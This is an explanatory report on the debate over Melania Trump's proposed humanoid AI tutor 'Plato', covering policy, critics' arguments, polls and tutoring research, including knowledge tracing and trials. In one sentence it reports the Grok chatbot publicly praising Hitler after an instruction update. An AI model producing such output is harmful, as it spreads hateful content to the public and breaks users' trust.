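Many states have been moving the other way, toward less technology in the classroom or at least more rules for it, starting with phones. Florida restricted phones in class by law in 2023, and more than 30 states had laws or policies on phones in schools by the end of 2025. North Carolina, one of those states, passed a law in 2025 that requires districts to keep students' phones and similar devices out of lessons, with exceptions that include a teacher's permission. That law covers the pupils Melania Trump met in Jefferson, whose county is adding an AI program that runs on a different kind of screen.

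These policies don't strictly contradict each other, because a phone in a student's pocket is mostly a distraction, while a teacher can choose when to open a tutoring program. But parents who worry about how much time their children spend with devices overall may not care much about the distinction.

States have also begun to write rules for AI itself, and some of them directly concern the work Plato would do. An Illinois law of 2025 requires a qualified human instructor for community college courses and forbids the colleges to use AI as the only source of instruction. It doesn't apply to schools, but legislators could extend it to them by adding a sentence or two. Nevada, in the same year, barred public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists and social workers. A robot there could probably respond to a pupil's "emotional state" when choosing the next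 exercise, but it could not legally try to treat the pupil's anxiety. Ohio required every district to adopt a policy on AI by 1 July 2026 but left most of the content to the districts.

In a December 2025 order aimed at restraining state regulation of AI, President Trump told officials to challenge state laws they considered burdensome and to draft a national standard for Congress. He exempted child safety and the states' own purchase and use of AI from the proposed standard, so it would probably leave states free to decide what their public schools buy.

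Tracy Weeks, who directs education policy at the software company Instructure, told Giella that school districts know they must prepare children for AI but also want to be "mindful of things like screen time". Instructure sells the learning platform Canvas to schools, so Weeks has a stake in preparing children for AI, which makes her mention of screen time more telling.

State rules of this kind apply to schools and colleges. Almost none of them would apply to a family that bought a robot for its home, and neither would the federal guidance about teachers.

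## How did educators, politicians and commentators respond?

The country's two largest teachers' unions condemned the proposal on 26 March, the day after the speech. Senator Bernie Sanders and the office of California's governor also rejected it. Most of its public defenders were conservative commentators, but other conservatives disliked it about as much as the unions did. Many critics treated the proposal as a plan to replace schoolteachers, although Melania Trump had described a home tutor. Only some of their objections apply equally to a home tutor.

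### The human part of teaching

Becky Pringle, president of the National Education Association, said that no technology can replace "the human connection at the heart of teaching and learning", but accepted that AI can improve teaching if schools use it safely (NEA, 2026). Randi Weingarten, president of the smaller American Federation of Teachers, was angrier. According to the AFT, she said that Melania Trump had "said the quiet part out loud" and that a robot could never replace the "daily magic" between teachers and students.

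Six weeks later, in *Melania Trump’s robot reveals what this administration really thinks of children*, Weingarten (2026) gave examples of what she meant. A teacher in Minnesota keeps a beanbag chair at the back of her classroom for a homeless student who sometimes needs to rest. Another, in Kansas, steps into the hallway to help a 10-year-old calm down and return to class. School staff organize grocery deliveries for families too afraid of immigration agents to go out.

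Trump didn't say that Plato would do any of this. But a home tutor wouldn't stop a school from doing it, so the examples are good reasons to keep schools and teachers but give little reason to refuse a home tutor. Weingarten also complained that the unveiling included nothing about the judgment teachers use to adapt a lesson or encourage critical thinking. Trump did promise adapted lessons and critical thinking in her speech, but she credited them to the robot and never mentioned teachers' judgment.

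Some teachers also responded. In *Melania Told Us a Robot Can Replace Teachers. My Students Disagree*, Rosenberg (2026) asked her high school history students in New York City whether humanoid robots should replace their teachers, and all of them said no. They said a robot can't see when a student is struggling, share something from its own life, or build the trust that makes a teenager want to come to school and try. They also asked who would control what a robot teaches.

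Rosenberg's students were happy for teachers to use AI for grading, extra support and personalized learning. The last two are most of what Melania Trump promised from Plato, so the students might have answered differently if Rosenberg had asked about a tutor at home. Rosenberg wrote that Trump had not "bothered to draw" the line between a tool and a replacement, but Trump had drawn it in print a month earlier.

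Brooke Posner, who is training to teach mathematics and special education, had a similar view. She said in the Marist Circle's *Melania Trump’s Ideal Future For Education* that AI in education has pros and cons, but that the goal should not be to replace teachers.

Others made jokes. The humor site Bored Teachers predicted that students would knock Plato over 50 times a day and then watch it lie there "like a helpless turtle". It also asked how a robot would cope with 30 children at 30 different levels, a real difficulty that teachers face every day, but one that arises only if the robot has a class to teach. According to East Wing Magazine's listing, The Atlantic ran a satire on 27 March about a day in class with "the Melania Trump–Mandated Robot Teacher".

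In Salon's *Why MAGA fears human teachers*, Maeve Adams, who directs the first-year writing program at Lehman College in New York, argued that students learn critical thinking so that they can persuade other people, and that this makes them accountable to those people. Students know that a machine has no needs or feelings, so arguing with one doesn't teach them the same responsibility. This argument applies even to a home tutor. If Adams is right, better software wouldn't make Melania Trump's forecast of "deeper critical thinking" come true.

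Her argument is more convincing for essays than for algebra, where the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who reads it. She also assumes that the student writes only for the machine, but a child could practice an argument with Plato in the evening and defend it in class the next day.

A related worry is children's social lives. Minding the Campus' *Melania Trump Presents AI-Powered Educators at White House Summit* (2026), an excerpt from an article for the conservative-leaning National Association of Scholars, argues that schools bring young people together and that time with an agreeable AI companion takes away from time learning to deal with people. Trump predicted that Plato would instead free up time for friends and sports. Neither outcome is certain. A child who finishes early could go out to play or stay in and keep talking to the robot, which may be easier company than other children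 because it is always patient.

Weingarten also said the idea "exacerbates" the harm that screens do to young people. The comparison is loose, since a talking robot doesn't need a screen, but she was speaking in a week when two juries had found against social media companies. One of them, in New Mexico, had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering young people (Common Dreams, 2026). Those cases were about products that keep children's attention for profit, and a company could build a robot tutor to do the same. Weingarten wanted Congress and the president to set limits, not only "courts and juries". Melania Trump had asked her guests to draft laws protecting children, so the two women agreed at least that legislation was necessary.

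### Who profits and who decides

Both unions accused the administration of serving technology companies. NEA president Pringle pointed out that President Trump had named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to an advisory panel the same day as the speech. She said educators should lead decisions about technology in education, "not billionaires or profit-driven corporations".

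The panel, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gives general advice and can't buy a robot or set a curriculum, and the shared date may be a coincidence. Pringle didn't mention a more direct connection, which is that Nvidia is an investor in Figure AI, the robot's maker. Nvidia's head joined the council on the day the first lady showed the robot to 45 countries. It is reasonable to ask the White House about this, though it isn't evidence of a deal.

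The speech's emphasis on business gives the unions' position some support, and Melania Trump did not ask her guests to consult teachers. The White House program included officials and companies, but neither union seems to have taken part.

The AFT works with AI companies and trains teachers to use AI through its National Academy for AI Instruction. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in July 2025 to support the $23 million project, which aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. Jacobs mentioned the academy's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in *Melania and the PlatoBot* when she wrote about Weingarten's attack on technology billionaires. Weingarten also mentioned the academy, praising a member there who shows special education teachers how to use AI "thoughtfully and responsibly".

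Her complaint about "lining the pockets of Big Tech billionaires" is a little awkward, since Microsoft and OpenAI attended the summit, have ties to Figure AI and pay for her union's academy. Her position is still consistent if her concern is control. The union decides what teachers learn about AI at the academy, and teachers then decide whether to use it, whereas a company would write and deliver Plato's lessons. But depending on a company's money may make it harder for the AFT to criticize that company's products, and the union would have to guard against that.

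The unions raised the question of control again at a Capitol Hill press conference with Sanders and other labor leaders. Weingarten said that a human being must be "in charge of society, not a robot, and not a chatbot", according to the AFT. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* quotes Pringle as saying that "despite the false claims of the first lady", AI robots cannot replace human teachers. Melania Trump's speech of 25 March did not claim that they could.

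Most of that event was about jobs in general. Sanders wanted a moratorium on building data centers, and Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers compared AI to the NAFTA trade agreement, which many people blame for the loss of factory jobs. The robot teacher was a convenient example of this much broader fear about jobs. Critics of the teachers' unions often point out that teachers have jobs to protect too. The unions therefore have an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make their arguments about children wrong.

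### Money for teachers

Sanders rejected the idea on 27 March, writing "Call me a radical, but NO", according to Common Dreams. He said the country should attract "the best and brightest" to teaching and pay them decently, not replace teachers with robots. The press office of Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, replied "…how about no", The Daily Beast reported.

Newsom doesn't oppose AI in education either. In August 2025 he signed agreements with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft to bring AI training to California's high schools and public colleges. Three of those companies were at the White House summit.

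There is no federal program to buy robots, though Sanders' argument about priorities would be a strong one against such a program. Trump did say that government "creates scale", which could eventually mean public purchases, and robots and salaries might well then compete for the same money.

In The Fulcrum's *Humanoid Educators Will Widen Inequality*, Erezi Ogbo-Gebhardt, an information scientist at North Carolina Central University, argues that the country has enough qualified people to teach but too little money to pay them. She is responding to a claim she expects from supporters, that humanoids would relieve a shortage of qualified teachers. She also argues that every dollar invested in Plato is a dollar that doesn't go to salaries or classrooms. This is true of a school district's money, but not of money from investors or from families buying a robot for their home, because that money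 would not otherwise have gone to a school.

Kali Fontanilla, a former teacher, argued in Capital Research Center's *Why a humanoid teacher is still less scary than an activist teacher* that the robot, which she priced at around $25,000, would be much cheaper than paying a "left-leaning activist teacher". The comparison makes sense only if the robot replaces the teacher. Earlier in the article, however, she says that robots would give teachers practical support and free them to teach, in which case a school would pay for both. Fontanilla and Sanders disagree about almost everything else in the proposal, but both treat the robot as an alternative to paying a teacher, which Trump hadn't done.

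### Melania Trump's reply

Melania Trump answered her critics on Friday 27 March in a post on her official X account, East Wing Magazine reported. She wrote that "America must strive to improve" and could raise children's academic performance by using AI "as a tool in the education process". She said teachers were embracing AI, citing the 2,700 schools that had joined her January workshop and the entries to the Presidential AI Challenge from all 50 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C.

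The rest of the post mostly repeated the speech, though she added that children would also have more time for family. She ended with two questions, suggesting that teachers should use AI to give children "the most current, accurate knowledge" and that technology should help children work on their weaknesses at home if their families can't get private tutoring.

The post answers the charge that AI would replace teachers fairly well. It twice calls AI a tool, and in her first question a teacher is using it. It doesn't answer the unions' complaints about profit and control, or Weingarten's about screens. The school numbers show that many schools are curious about AI, but not that AI tutors work or that anyone wants a robot, because AI doesn't teach the children in either program.

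On her question about accurate knowledge, teachers should use accurate sources, and AI is sometimes one. But language models still make mistakes, and a teacher who can't spot those mistakes will pass them on.

Melania Trump wrote about the idea at greater length for Fox News on 4 April, in *AI could improve teaching and help deliver a world-class education* (Trump, 2026). She told "naysayers" to stop "fearmongering about robots" and called AI "a great equalizer". She wrote that teachers would "remain the foundation of education" while their roles "evolve", with AI giving them up-to-date information and more time for mentoring. This is a much clearer commitment to teachers than anything in the speech, though "evolve" could cover many kinds of change.

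She also argued that every major leap in education has come from technology, citing the printing press, the computer and the internet. The printing press is a good example, but free public schools, compulsory attendance and the admission of girls were also leaps, and they came from laws and political campaigns. She warned that China is "aggressively" bringing AI into education and that limiting American children's access would put them at a disadvantage. Critics who wanted limits could reply that China's rapid adoption doesn't show that the products are safe.

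In the op-ed, she defends only software and doesn't mention Plato. She mentions robots twice, once to dismiss the fear of them and once to deny that they will replace teachers.

### Tutoring for families who can't afford it

Melania Trump's question about private tutoring is the best argument in either reply. She pointed out that only wealthier families could afford tutors in the past, and that an AI tutor can explain things at any hour to a student in a remote or poor community. The unions compared a machine with a good teacher, while she compared it with the lack of any help that many children face when they get stuck on their homework in the evening.

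Jack Brewer, who runs the Brewer Group, agreed on Fox News that AI could help close the gap for underserved children (*First lady Melania Trump highlights future of AI and education*). Concerns about screen time also came up, and he stressed that parents need to stay involved. In *Social Conservatives Should Have Melania's Back on AI* (2026), Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, argued that robots can supplement teachers, particularly at home and in tutoring, and that a robot is better than an incompetent teacher or no assistant at all. He also said that a robot helped to "dramatically" raise performance at an Arizona school, but he did not name the school or give any results.

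Steidler accused Weingarten of distorting the summit, and the charge is partly fair. He then wrote that she had accused the first lady of wanting to "entirely" replace teachers, but "entirely" is his word, and the phrase he quoted after it comes from the union's introduction to her statement.

Ogbo-Gebhardt predicted the opposite in The Fulcrum. She expects competent human teachers to become a luxury for the very rich, while middle-class families make do with humanoids and poor families stay in underfunded schools. She also thinks middle- and low-income families would become "unpaid beta testers" for a product that its developers might not let their own children use. She named several technology executives, including Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, who have talked about limiting their children's screen time.

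Her forecast depends on robots replacing human teachers in ordinary schools. She described Plato as a replacement for teachers that could homeschool children, and if that premise is wrong, most of the forecast is wrong too. The point about testing holds either way. Wealthy families can buy a robot as an extra and still hire a human tutor, while a family that relies on the robot alone has no one to notice if it teaches badly.

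Trump's argument also supports software much better than it supports a humanoid. A family that can't afford a tutor almost certainly can't afford a $25,000 robot unless a company or the government pays, but it may already own a phone that can run an AI tutor. Her question is therefore a good reason to test cheap tutoring software with poorer children, but a very weak argument for Plato.

Ogbo-Gebhardt's remedy would suit people on both sides. She wants Congress to require research into humanoid educators, covering learning, critical thinking, social development and safety. AI companies would pay for the research, and teachers, researchers and families would take part. The researchers would publish their findings before any large-scale use. The research would need some protection against the companies' influence, but she doesn't say what that would be.

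### Would a robot be politically neutral?

Some supporters wanted robot teachers because they expected them to keep politics out of lessons. Capital Research Center fellow Fontanilla wrote that a "politically neutral machine" would teach reading, writing and math without telling children that their skin color makes them oppressors or victims, or encouraging a girl to question her gender identity. The conservative radio host Steve Gruber described the idea as "Math without a manifesto". Trump had not promised this, and her speech did not discuss teachers' politics.

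Fontanilla also made a practical point that Trump could have used to support her proposal. In a crowded class where levels vary a lot, a single teacher often can't adjust work to each student's level, which teachers call "differentiation." A machine that works with one child at a time doesn't have that problem, though how well its software adapts is a question for research.

The claim of neutrality is weaker. A language model can pick up a slant from its training text or from its developers' later adjustments. Researchers who have given political questionnaires to popular chatbots have mostly found the answers somewhat left of center, which is not what Fontanilla wants. Companies can also change a model's behavior quickly. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, one of the companies at the summit, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed an update that had changed Grok's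 instructions.

President Trump evidently doesn't believe that AI is neutral by default. The same month, he signed an order against "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Minding the Campus quoted a conservative magazine's claim that the technology "carries its own ideological baggage".

Whether a lesson can be neutral depends largely on the subject. Most human teachers already teach fractions neutrally, but Melania Trump's list of subjects for Plato included history, philosophy and literature. A history tutor has to decide how much time to spend on slavery or the Cold War, which causes to emphasize and what to leave out. People disagree about those choices for political reasons, so no selection will seem neutral to everyone.

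Fontanilla didn't mention one advantage of a robot, which is that it can keep a record of every lesson. Parents could then read exactly what it told their child, which they can't do with a teacher's remarks in class. But a biased software update could reach every child with the same robot overnight, while a biased teacher reaches perhaps 150 students a year.

Fontanilla called robots in classrooms "creepy" and cited a lawsuit by Figure AI's former head of product safety, who alleges being fired for warning that the company's robots could fracture a skull. But she concluded that some parents would still prefer the robot. Weingarten had called the first lady's presentation "every parent's nightmare", and Fontanilla replied that the real nightmare for many parents is a school that hides a child's change of gender identity from them. Neither offered evidence of how many parents agree.

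### Suspicions about motive

Salon writer Amanda Marcotte saw the proposal's purpose as entirely political. She argued that Republicans have long feared public schools because children learn empathy, curiosity and critical thinking there, and may then question authority. In her view, the economy still needs people who can read and calculate, so the right dreams of bypassing teachers and "downloading" basic skills into students. She considered Trump's promise of critical thinking a cover for that goal.

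Weingarten made much the same accusation in her May essay, writing that the administration wants to turn public education into a source of income for billionaires and produce "a docile generation". The half of the speech about business fits the claim about income, at least loosely. Weingarten based the claim about docility on nothing in the speech, but inferred it from other policies, such as private-school vouchers and the dismantling of the Education Department.

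Marcotte's theory is hard to test because it treats a promise of independent reasoning as evidence of a plot against independent reasoning. Fontanilla's article supports the theory better than the speech does, because in it she openly welcomes a machine as a way to avoid teachers whose politics she dislikes. But Fontanilla doesn't work for the White House, and she wanted less politics in lessons, which is different from wanting students to think less.

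Marcotte, citing the Slate writer Rebecca Onion, reported that Melania Trump "explicitly" offered AI teachers as a way to leave school for homeschooling, but Trump's speech doesn't mention homeschooling.

Marcotte has stronger evidence about Alpha School, the chain that McMahon has praised. McMahon said after a visit that the schools are "not replacing teachers", but the news site 404 Media obtained internal documents that described the goal as having "no humans in the loop", according to Salon. Trump didn't mention Alpha in her speech. Still, if a company that the education secretary admires has that goal, it is understandable that teachers doubt official reassurances.

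### Doubts on the right

Press accounts don't seem to quote any elected Republican for or against the robot teacher. Activists and writers on the right argued about it quite heatedly.

The writer Joe Allen described the idea as a way to "own the libs" by feeding children to Moloch, a god associated in the Bible with child sacrifice. He said digital technology had already made half of these children functionally illiterate. The New American, which quoted him, called the president's new advisers "Big Tech oligarchs" and objected to replacing human connection with humanoid "teachers". Apart from its references to a "Deep State", its complaint is similar to the NEA's. Like several critics on the left, the magazine also wrongly described Melania Trump as putting robots in the classroom.

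Besides worrying about children's social lives, Minding the Campus argued that AI recombines patterns and has no understanding or convictions of its own to pass on. It also blamed classroom technology for falling scores. Results on 21 national exams rose from 1994 until sometime between 2012 and 2015, when screens became common in class, and have fallen since. American schools spent $30 billion on education technology in 2024.

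The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause, because smartphones spread outside school in the same years and the pandemic closed schools in 2020. Most of the technology was also very different from a tutor that responds to each answer. Whether AI can teach understanding without having any is partly a philosophical question, but a trial could test whether its students understand more.

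The article ended with a joke that administrators would be better candidates for replacement. In a comment below it, a former high school teacher said they seriously wanted a robot to patrol the hallways, take attendance and read the morning announcements. Unlike Plato, the robot teacher in Melania Trump's proposal, this robot would handle supervision and paperwork and leave the teaching to a human.

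The religious criticism was about pride. Religion News Service compared Plato to a machine in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* that a professor turns to produce random phrases from all the words of his language. The column reads the satire by Swift, a clergyman, as a warning to people who refuse to accept human limits and expect technical progress to save them. The resemblance is even closer than the column suggests, because Swift's professor boasts that his machine lets the most ignorant person write books on philosophy, poetry, politics, law, mathematics and theology without study, a list much like Trump's list of subjects for Plato.

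A trial couldn't settle this objection, because Plato could raise test scores and still encourage people to think that knowledge can be delivered to them. Trump's emphasis on "instantaneous" access leaves her open to it. But she never suggested that children could skip studying, and teachers of every faith have used new tools, including printed Bibles.

Steidler wrote his defense because of this unease. He complained that many social conservatives were staying out of the debate or raising "undue fears" about AI, which in his view helped the teachers' unions. The split widened in May, when more than 60 of President Trump's allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, urged him to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their letter concerned AI in general, but it put part of the president's base at odds with the White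 House's preference for light regulation. The first lady can't count on the support of that group when she promotes AI for children.

### Opinion polls

The main national polls on AI from that spring show that Melania Trump was speaking to a skeptical public, though none seems to have asked about robot teachers or an AI tutor at home.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI will do "more good than harm" or "more harm than good" in education. Interviewers phoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, so they finished two days before the speech, and the margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. The results were as follows:

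| Group | More harm | More good |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, April 2025 | 54% | 32% |
| All adults, March 2026 | 64% | 27% |
| Republicans, March 2026 | 61% | 31% |
| Democrats, March 2026 | 70% | 23% |
| Independents, March 2026 | 65% | 29% |

Republicans were only slightly less negative than Democrats, which fits the arguments among conservative writers. People were much more worried about education than about health care, where 45% expected more harm and 43% more good. But the question didn't specify what kind of AI it meant, so some people may have been thinking of students cheating on essays and others of a patient tutor.

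The poll is also relevant to the NEA's complaint about who decides. Only 5% of adults thought the people and organizations leading AI development represent their interests, while 47% thought they don't and 46% said they didn't know enough to say.

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, the week after the speech. It asked them to compare AI with professionals on 22 tasks, but did not include teaching. The closest task was probably therapy, which also depends on trust. 55% thought AI was worse at it than people, and 10% thought it was better. On Fontanilla's claim of neutrality, 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 56% trusted it not much or not at all.

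In an older poll, support for AI in education depended on how it would be used. The education association PDK surveyed 1,005 adults in June 2025, and 49% supported teachers using AI to prepare lessons, down from 62% a year before (Education Week, 2025). Letting students use AI to prepare their homework was the least popular use. Plato would presumably spend much of its time helping with homework, but people may feel differently about a tutor that explains the work than about a program that does it.

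Quinnipiac University asked people how they would want medical scans read if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, 14% wanted only a human, and 81% wanted both. A pollster could offer parents the same three choices for teaching a child to read, and ask separately about school and home.

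## Can software adapt lessons to a student's pace and prior knowledge?

Software can adapt lessons to a student's pace and prior knowledge, at least for skills that it can test with right and wrong answers. Since the 1990s, programs have used a student's answers to estimate what the student knows and choose the next exercise to match. AI tutors built on language models can also discuss the student's reasoning, and most trials have found that these tutors raise test scores modestly. But students tend to learn less when they let AI do the work for them. Melania Trump's forecasts of deeper thinking and more free time therefore depend heavily on how the tutor works and how the child uses it.

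### How a program adapts a lesson

A conventional adaptive tutor combines a model of the subject, a model of the student and a rule for choosing the next task. The model of the subject is a list of skills with exercises for each, usually in order. For example, multiplication comes before adding 1/3 and 1/4, because a child needs it to find a common denominator. The model of the student is an estimate of how likely the child is to have mastered each skill. A typical rule is to keep setting exercises on one skill until the estimate reaches 95%, and then move on to a skill that builds on it.

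The software accounts for prior knowledge in its starting estimates, which can come from a short placement test. Nobody has to set the pace, because a child who learns quickly reaches the threshold after a few exercises, while another may need 20.

Software that adapts lessons can only respond to gaps in the skills it tracks. If a child gets fraction problems wrong because she misreads the questions, and the software doesn't track reading, it will give her more fraction problems.

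### Estimating what a student knows

The classic method for estimating mastery is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). It treats each skill as either mastered or not. The program can't observe mastery directly, and answers can mislead it, because students make careless mistakes and lucky guesses. It therefore works with four numbers for each skill:

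- p is the current probability that the student has mastered the skill.
- s, the slip rate, is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who has mastered it.
- g, the guess rate, is the probability of a correct answer from a student who hasn't.
- t, the learning rate, is the probability that a student who hasn't mastered the skill will do so through one exercise.

After each answer, the program revises p with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The revised probability, q, is:

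After a correct answer: q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

After a wrong answer: q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The top of each fraction is the probability that the student has mastered the skill and gives this answer. The bottom is the probability of this answer from any student, with or without mastery. The student may also have learned something from the exercise, so the program makes one more adjustment:

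New p = q + (1 − q)t

Suppose p starts at 0.40 for a particular child, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. If she answers the first question correctly, the top of the fraction is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the bottom is 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48. Dividing gives 0.75, which the learning step raises to about 0.79. A second correct answer raises the estimate to about 0.95, enough to move on under the 95% rule. If she had answered the first question wrong, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.22, and she would then have needed three correct answers in a row to pass the threshold.

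Researchers can check these estimates by comparing the model's predictions with children's actual answers. After the first correct answer, the model predicts a 75% chance that this child will get the next question right. If children in her position get it right only half the time, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

The standard model makes some crude assumptions. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) points out that it ignores forgetting and treats skills as unrelated. A child who reached 0.95 in June would still be at 0.95 in September, after a summer without any math. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) notes that the slip, guess and learning rates are the same for every student. Later versions allow for forgetting and differences in learning speed. The mastery threshold is also a choice: *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes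 a program that simulates students, counts a skill as mastered from 0.70, and by that standard the child in the example would be done after one question.

Knowledge tracing suits arithmetic, spelling and grammar. Melania Trump's list of subjects for Plato also included art, philosophy and literature, where it is much harder to define the skills or mark an answer simply right or wrong.

### What language models add and lose

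A conventional program can respond only to answers its designers anticipated. If a child types "I added the bottoms because you add the tops", the program records an error and perhaps shows a prewritten hint. A language model can respond to the child's explanation by asking a question about it, making up a new example or putting the point in simpler words. It can do this in almost any subject without developers first writing thousands of exercises. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), describes this as an important advantage for poor countries.

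The main loss is a reliable model of the student, because a language model on its own keeps no running estimate for each skill. It works from the current conversation and any records the developer supplies. It may detect a child's confusion quite well, but it doesn't automatically produce a probability that researchers can check against the child's next answers.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the math platform Eedi, tested LearnLM, a Google language model adapted for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The trial randomly assigned the kind of help each student got, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and a clear difference in their results most likely comes from the help itself.

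When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave a prewritten hint or opened a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, with a person checking every message before the student saw it. The students then did as follows:

| Help after a wrong answer | Corrected the same question | Eventually resolved the misconception | Got the first question on the next topic right |
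|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most because students answered that question without help. LearnLM's result there was 5.5 percentage points higher than the human tutors', but the plausible range was from 1.4 points lower to 12.4 points higher, so the two may be equally good. Google and Eedi also have a commercial interest in the result.

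The supervisors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 messages with no more than a character or two changed, and later found only five factual errors. They stepped in most often because of the pace. LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had understood, and some students got frustrated and lost interest. One tutor imitated a typical child: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Melania Trump promised that Plato would be "always patient", but too much patience can frustrate students who are ready to move on.

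LearnLM also received no record of earlier sessions, so it couldn't tell that it had already helped a student twice. A fairly easy fix is to give a language model the estimates from a knowledge-tracing program. *BEAGLE* does this for its simulated students by writing "unknown", "partial" or "mastered" for each skill into the language model's instructions, and a tutor for real children could do the same.

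### From "two sigma" to more modest numbers

Researchers compare trials that use different tests by converting the results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely students' scores are spread. If a tutor has an effect of 0.2, an average student with the tutor scores about as well as a student at the 58th percentile without it. An effect of 1 would lift that average student to about the 84th percentile.

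In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported a much larger effect, which is now the most famous in this field. Students with a personal tutor did two standard deviations better than students in an ordinary class, which would put the average tutored student at about the 98th percentile of that class. He called the search for an affordable way to match this the "two sigma problem", after the Greek letter for standard deviation. Companies that sell AI tutors still quote him, and De Simone and colleagues cite his figure as an established result.

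It was probably never a realistic target. Bloom relied mainly on short experiments by two of his doctoral students. The tutored children also took extra tests and had to correct their mistakes before going on, so tutoring wasn't the only difference between them and the children in ordinary classes.

Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist, reviewed the research in 2011 and estimated an effect of about 0.79 for human tutors and 0.76 for software that responds to each step of a student's solution. Software came this close mainly because human tutors had turned out to be much less effective than Bloom thought. Estimates for human tutoring have since fallen further. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a pooled effect of 0.29 for structured human tutoring programs. That is still a good result, since the median effect in 747 randomized trials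 of all kinds of educational programs is 0.10.

Adaptive software had produced good results in some places before language models. In India, an after-school program for middle school students had effect sizes of 0.37 in math and 0.23 in Hindi after four and a half months, according to De Simone and colleagues. But children in such a program also get extra lessons, practice and quick feedback. A 2025 review of 28 studies with nearly 5,000 schoolchildren found generally positive effects for AI-driven tutoring systems. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* reports that the advantage nearly vanished when the comparison was simpler software that also kept students active, so most of the benefit may come from practice rather than adaptation.

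To measure the effect of adaptation alone, researchers have to give everyone the same tutor and adapt it for only some students. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 experiment of this kind by Chung and colleagues in a high school programming course. Students whose tutor adjusted the order and difficulty of the problems to each of them did better on the final exam than students whose tutor used a fixed sequence.

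### Trials with language-model tutors

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 experiments on language models and learning, leaving out their own. The average effect was 0.19, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Good human tutoring programs achieve more, though the ranges probably overlap, and AI costs far less. The average combines AI tutors that make students think with ordinary chatbots that give them answers.

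One of the strongest results comes from Harvard, where the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller taught two lessons to 194 students in an introductory course in the fall of 2023. Each student took one lesson with an AI tutor and the other in class. Their paper, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports that students learned more in less time with the AI tutor. The median gain was more than twice as large as in class, according to Harvard (2024).

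The comparison was demanding because the class already used active learning, in which students solve problems together and the lecturer responds. The AI tutor also differed greatly from an ordinary chatbot. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported that Kestin gave it the same activities and feedback notes he used in class and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The trial therefore supports using a carefully prepared tutor with motivated adults over two lessons. Kestin warned in Scientific American that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge" that they can't use elsewhere.

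In *StudentBench* (2026), a much larger study, 2,383 participants had an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools. AI tutoring was statistically equivalent to expert human tutoring, meaning any difference was probably smaller than a margin the researchers had chosen. One AI tutor achieved this for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. That supports Melania Trump's argument about families who can't afford a private tutor, at least for teenagers and adults preparing for a standardized exam.

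*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a still larger trial, with 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tool they thought would help their own students, rather than testing one product. Results improved on supervised, in-person exams. This is good evidence for AI directed by teachers, but Plato, as Trump described it in March, involved no teacher.

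The World Bank's trial in Nigeria involved students closer to school age. De Simone and colleagues invited first-year senior secondary students, typically 15 years old, at nine public schools in Benin City to an after-school English program. About half were interested, and a lottery decided who got in. Over six weeks in 2024, the students attended up to 12 sessions of 90 minutes in a computer lab, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and then walked around to keep them on task.

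The effect was about 0.23 in English and 0.21 on the regular end-of-year exam, which covered much more than the program had. These are solid results, especially given the power cuts and unreliable internet. But the other students got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 additional hours of teacher-supervised English. The World Bank team also put the overall gain at one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a figure that depends as much on how little students there usually learn in a year as on the chatbot.

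In Benin City, AI raised results for all groups of students and helped girls, who had started out behind boys, to catch up. But students who already had better grades or came from better-off families gained more, so those two gaps widened. Melania Trump's description of AI as "a great equalizer" therefore fits the results for girls and boys, but not those for grades or family background.

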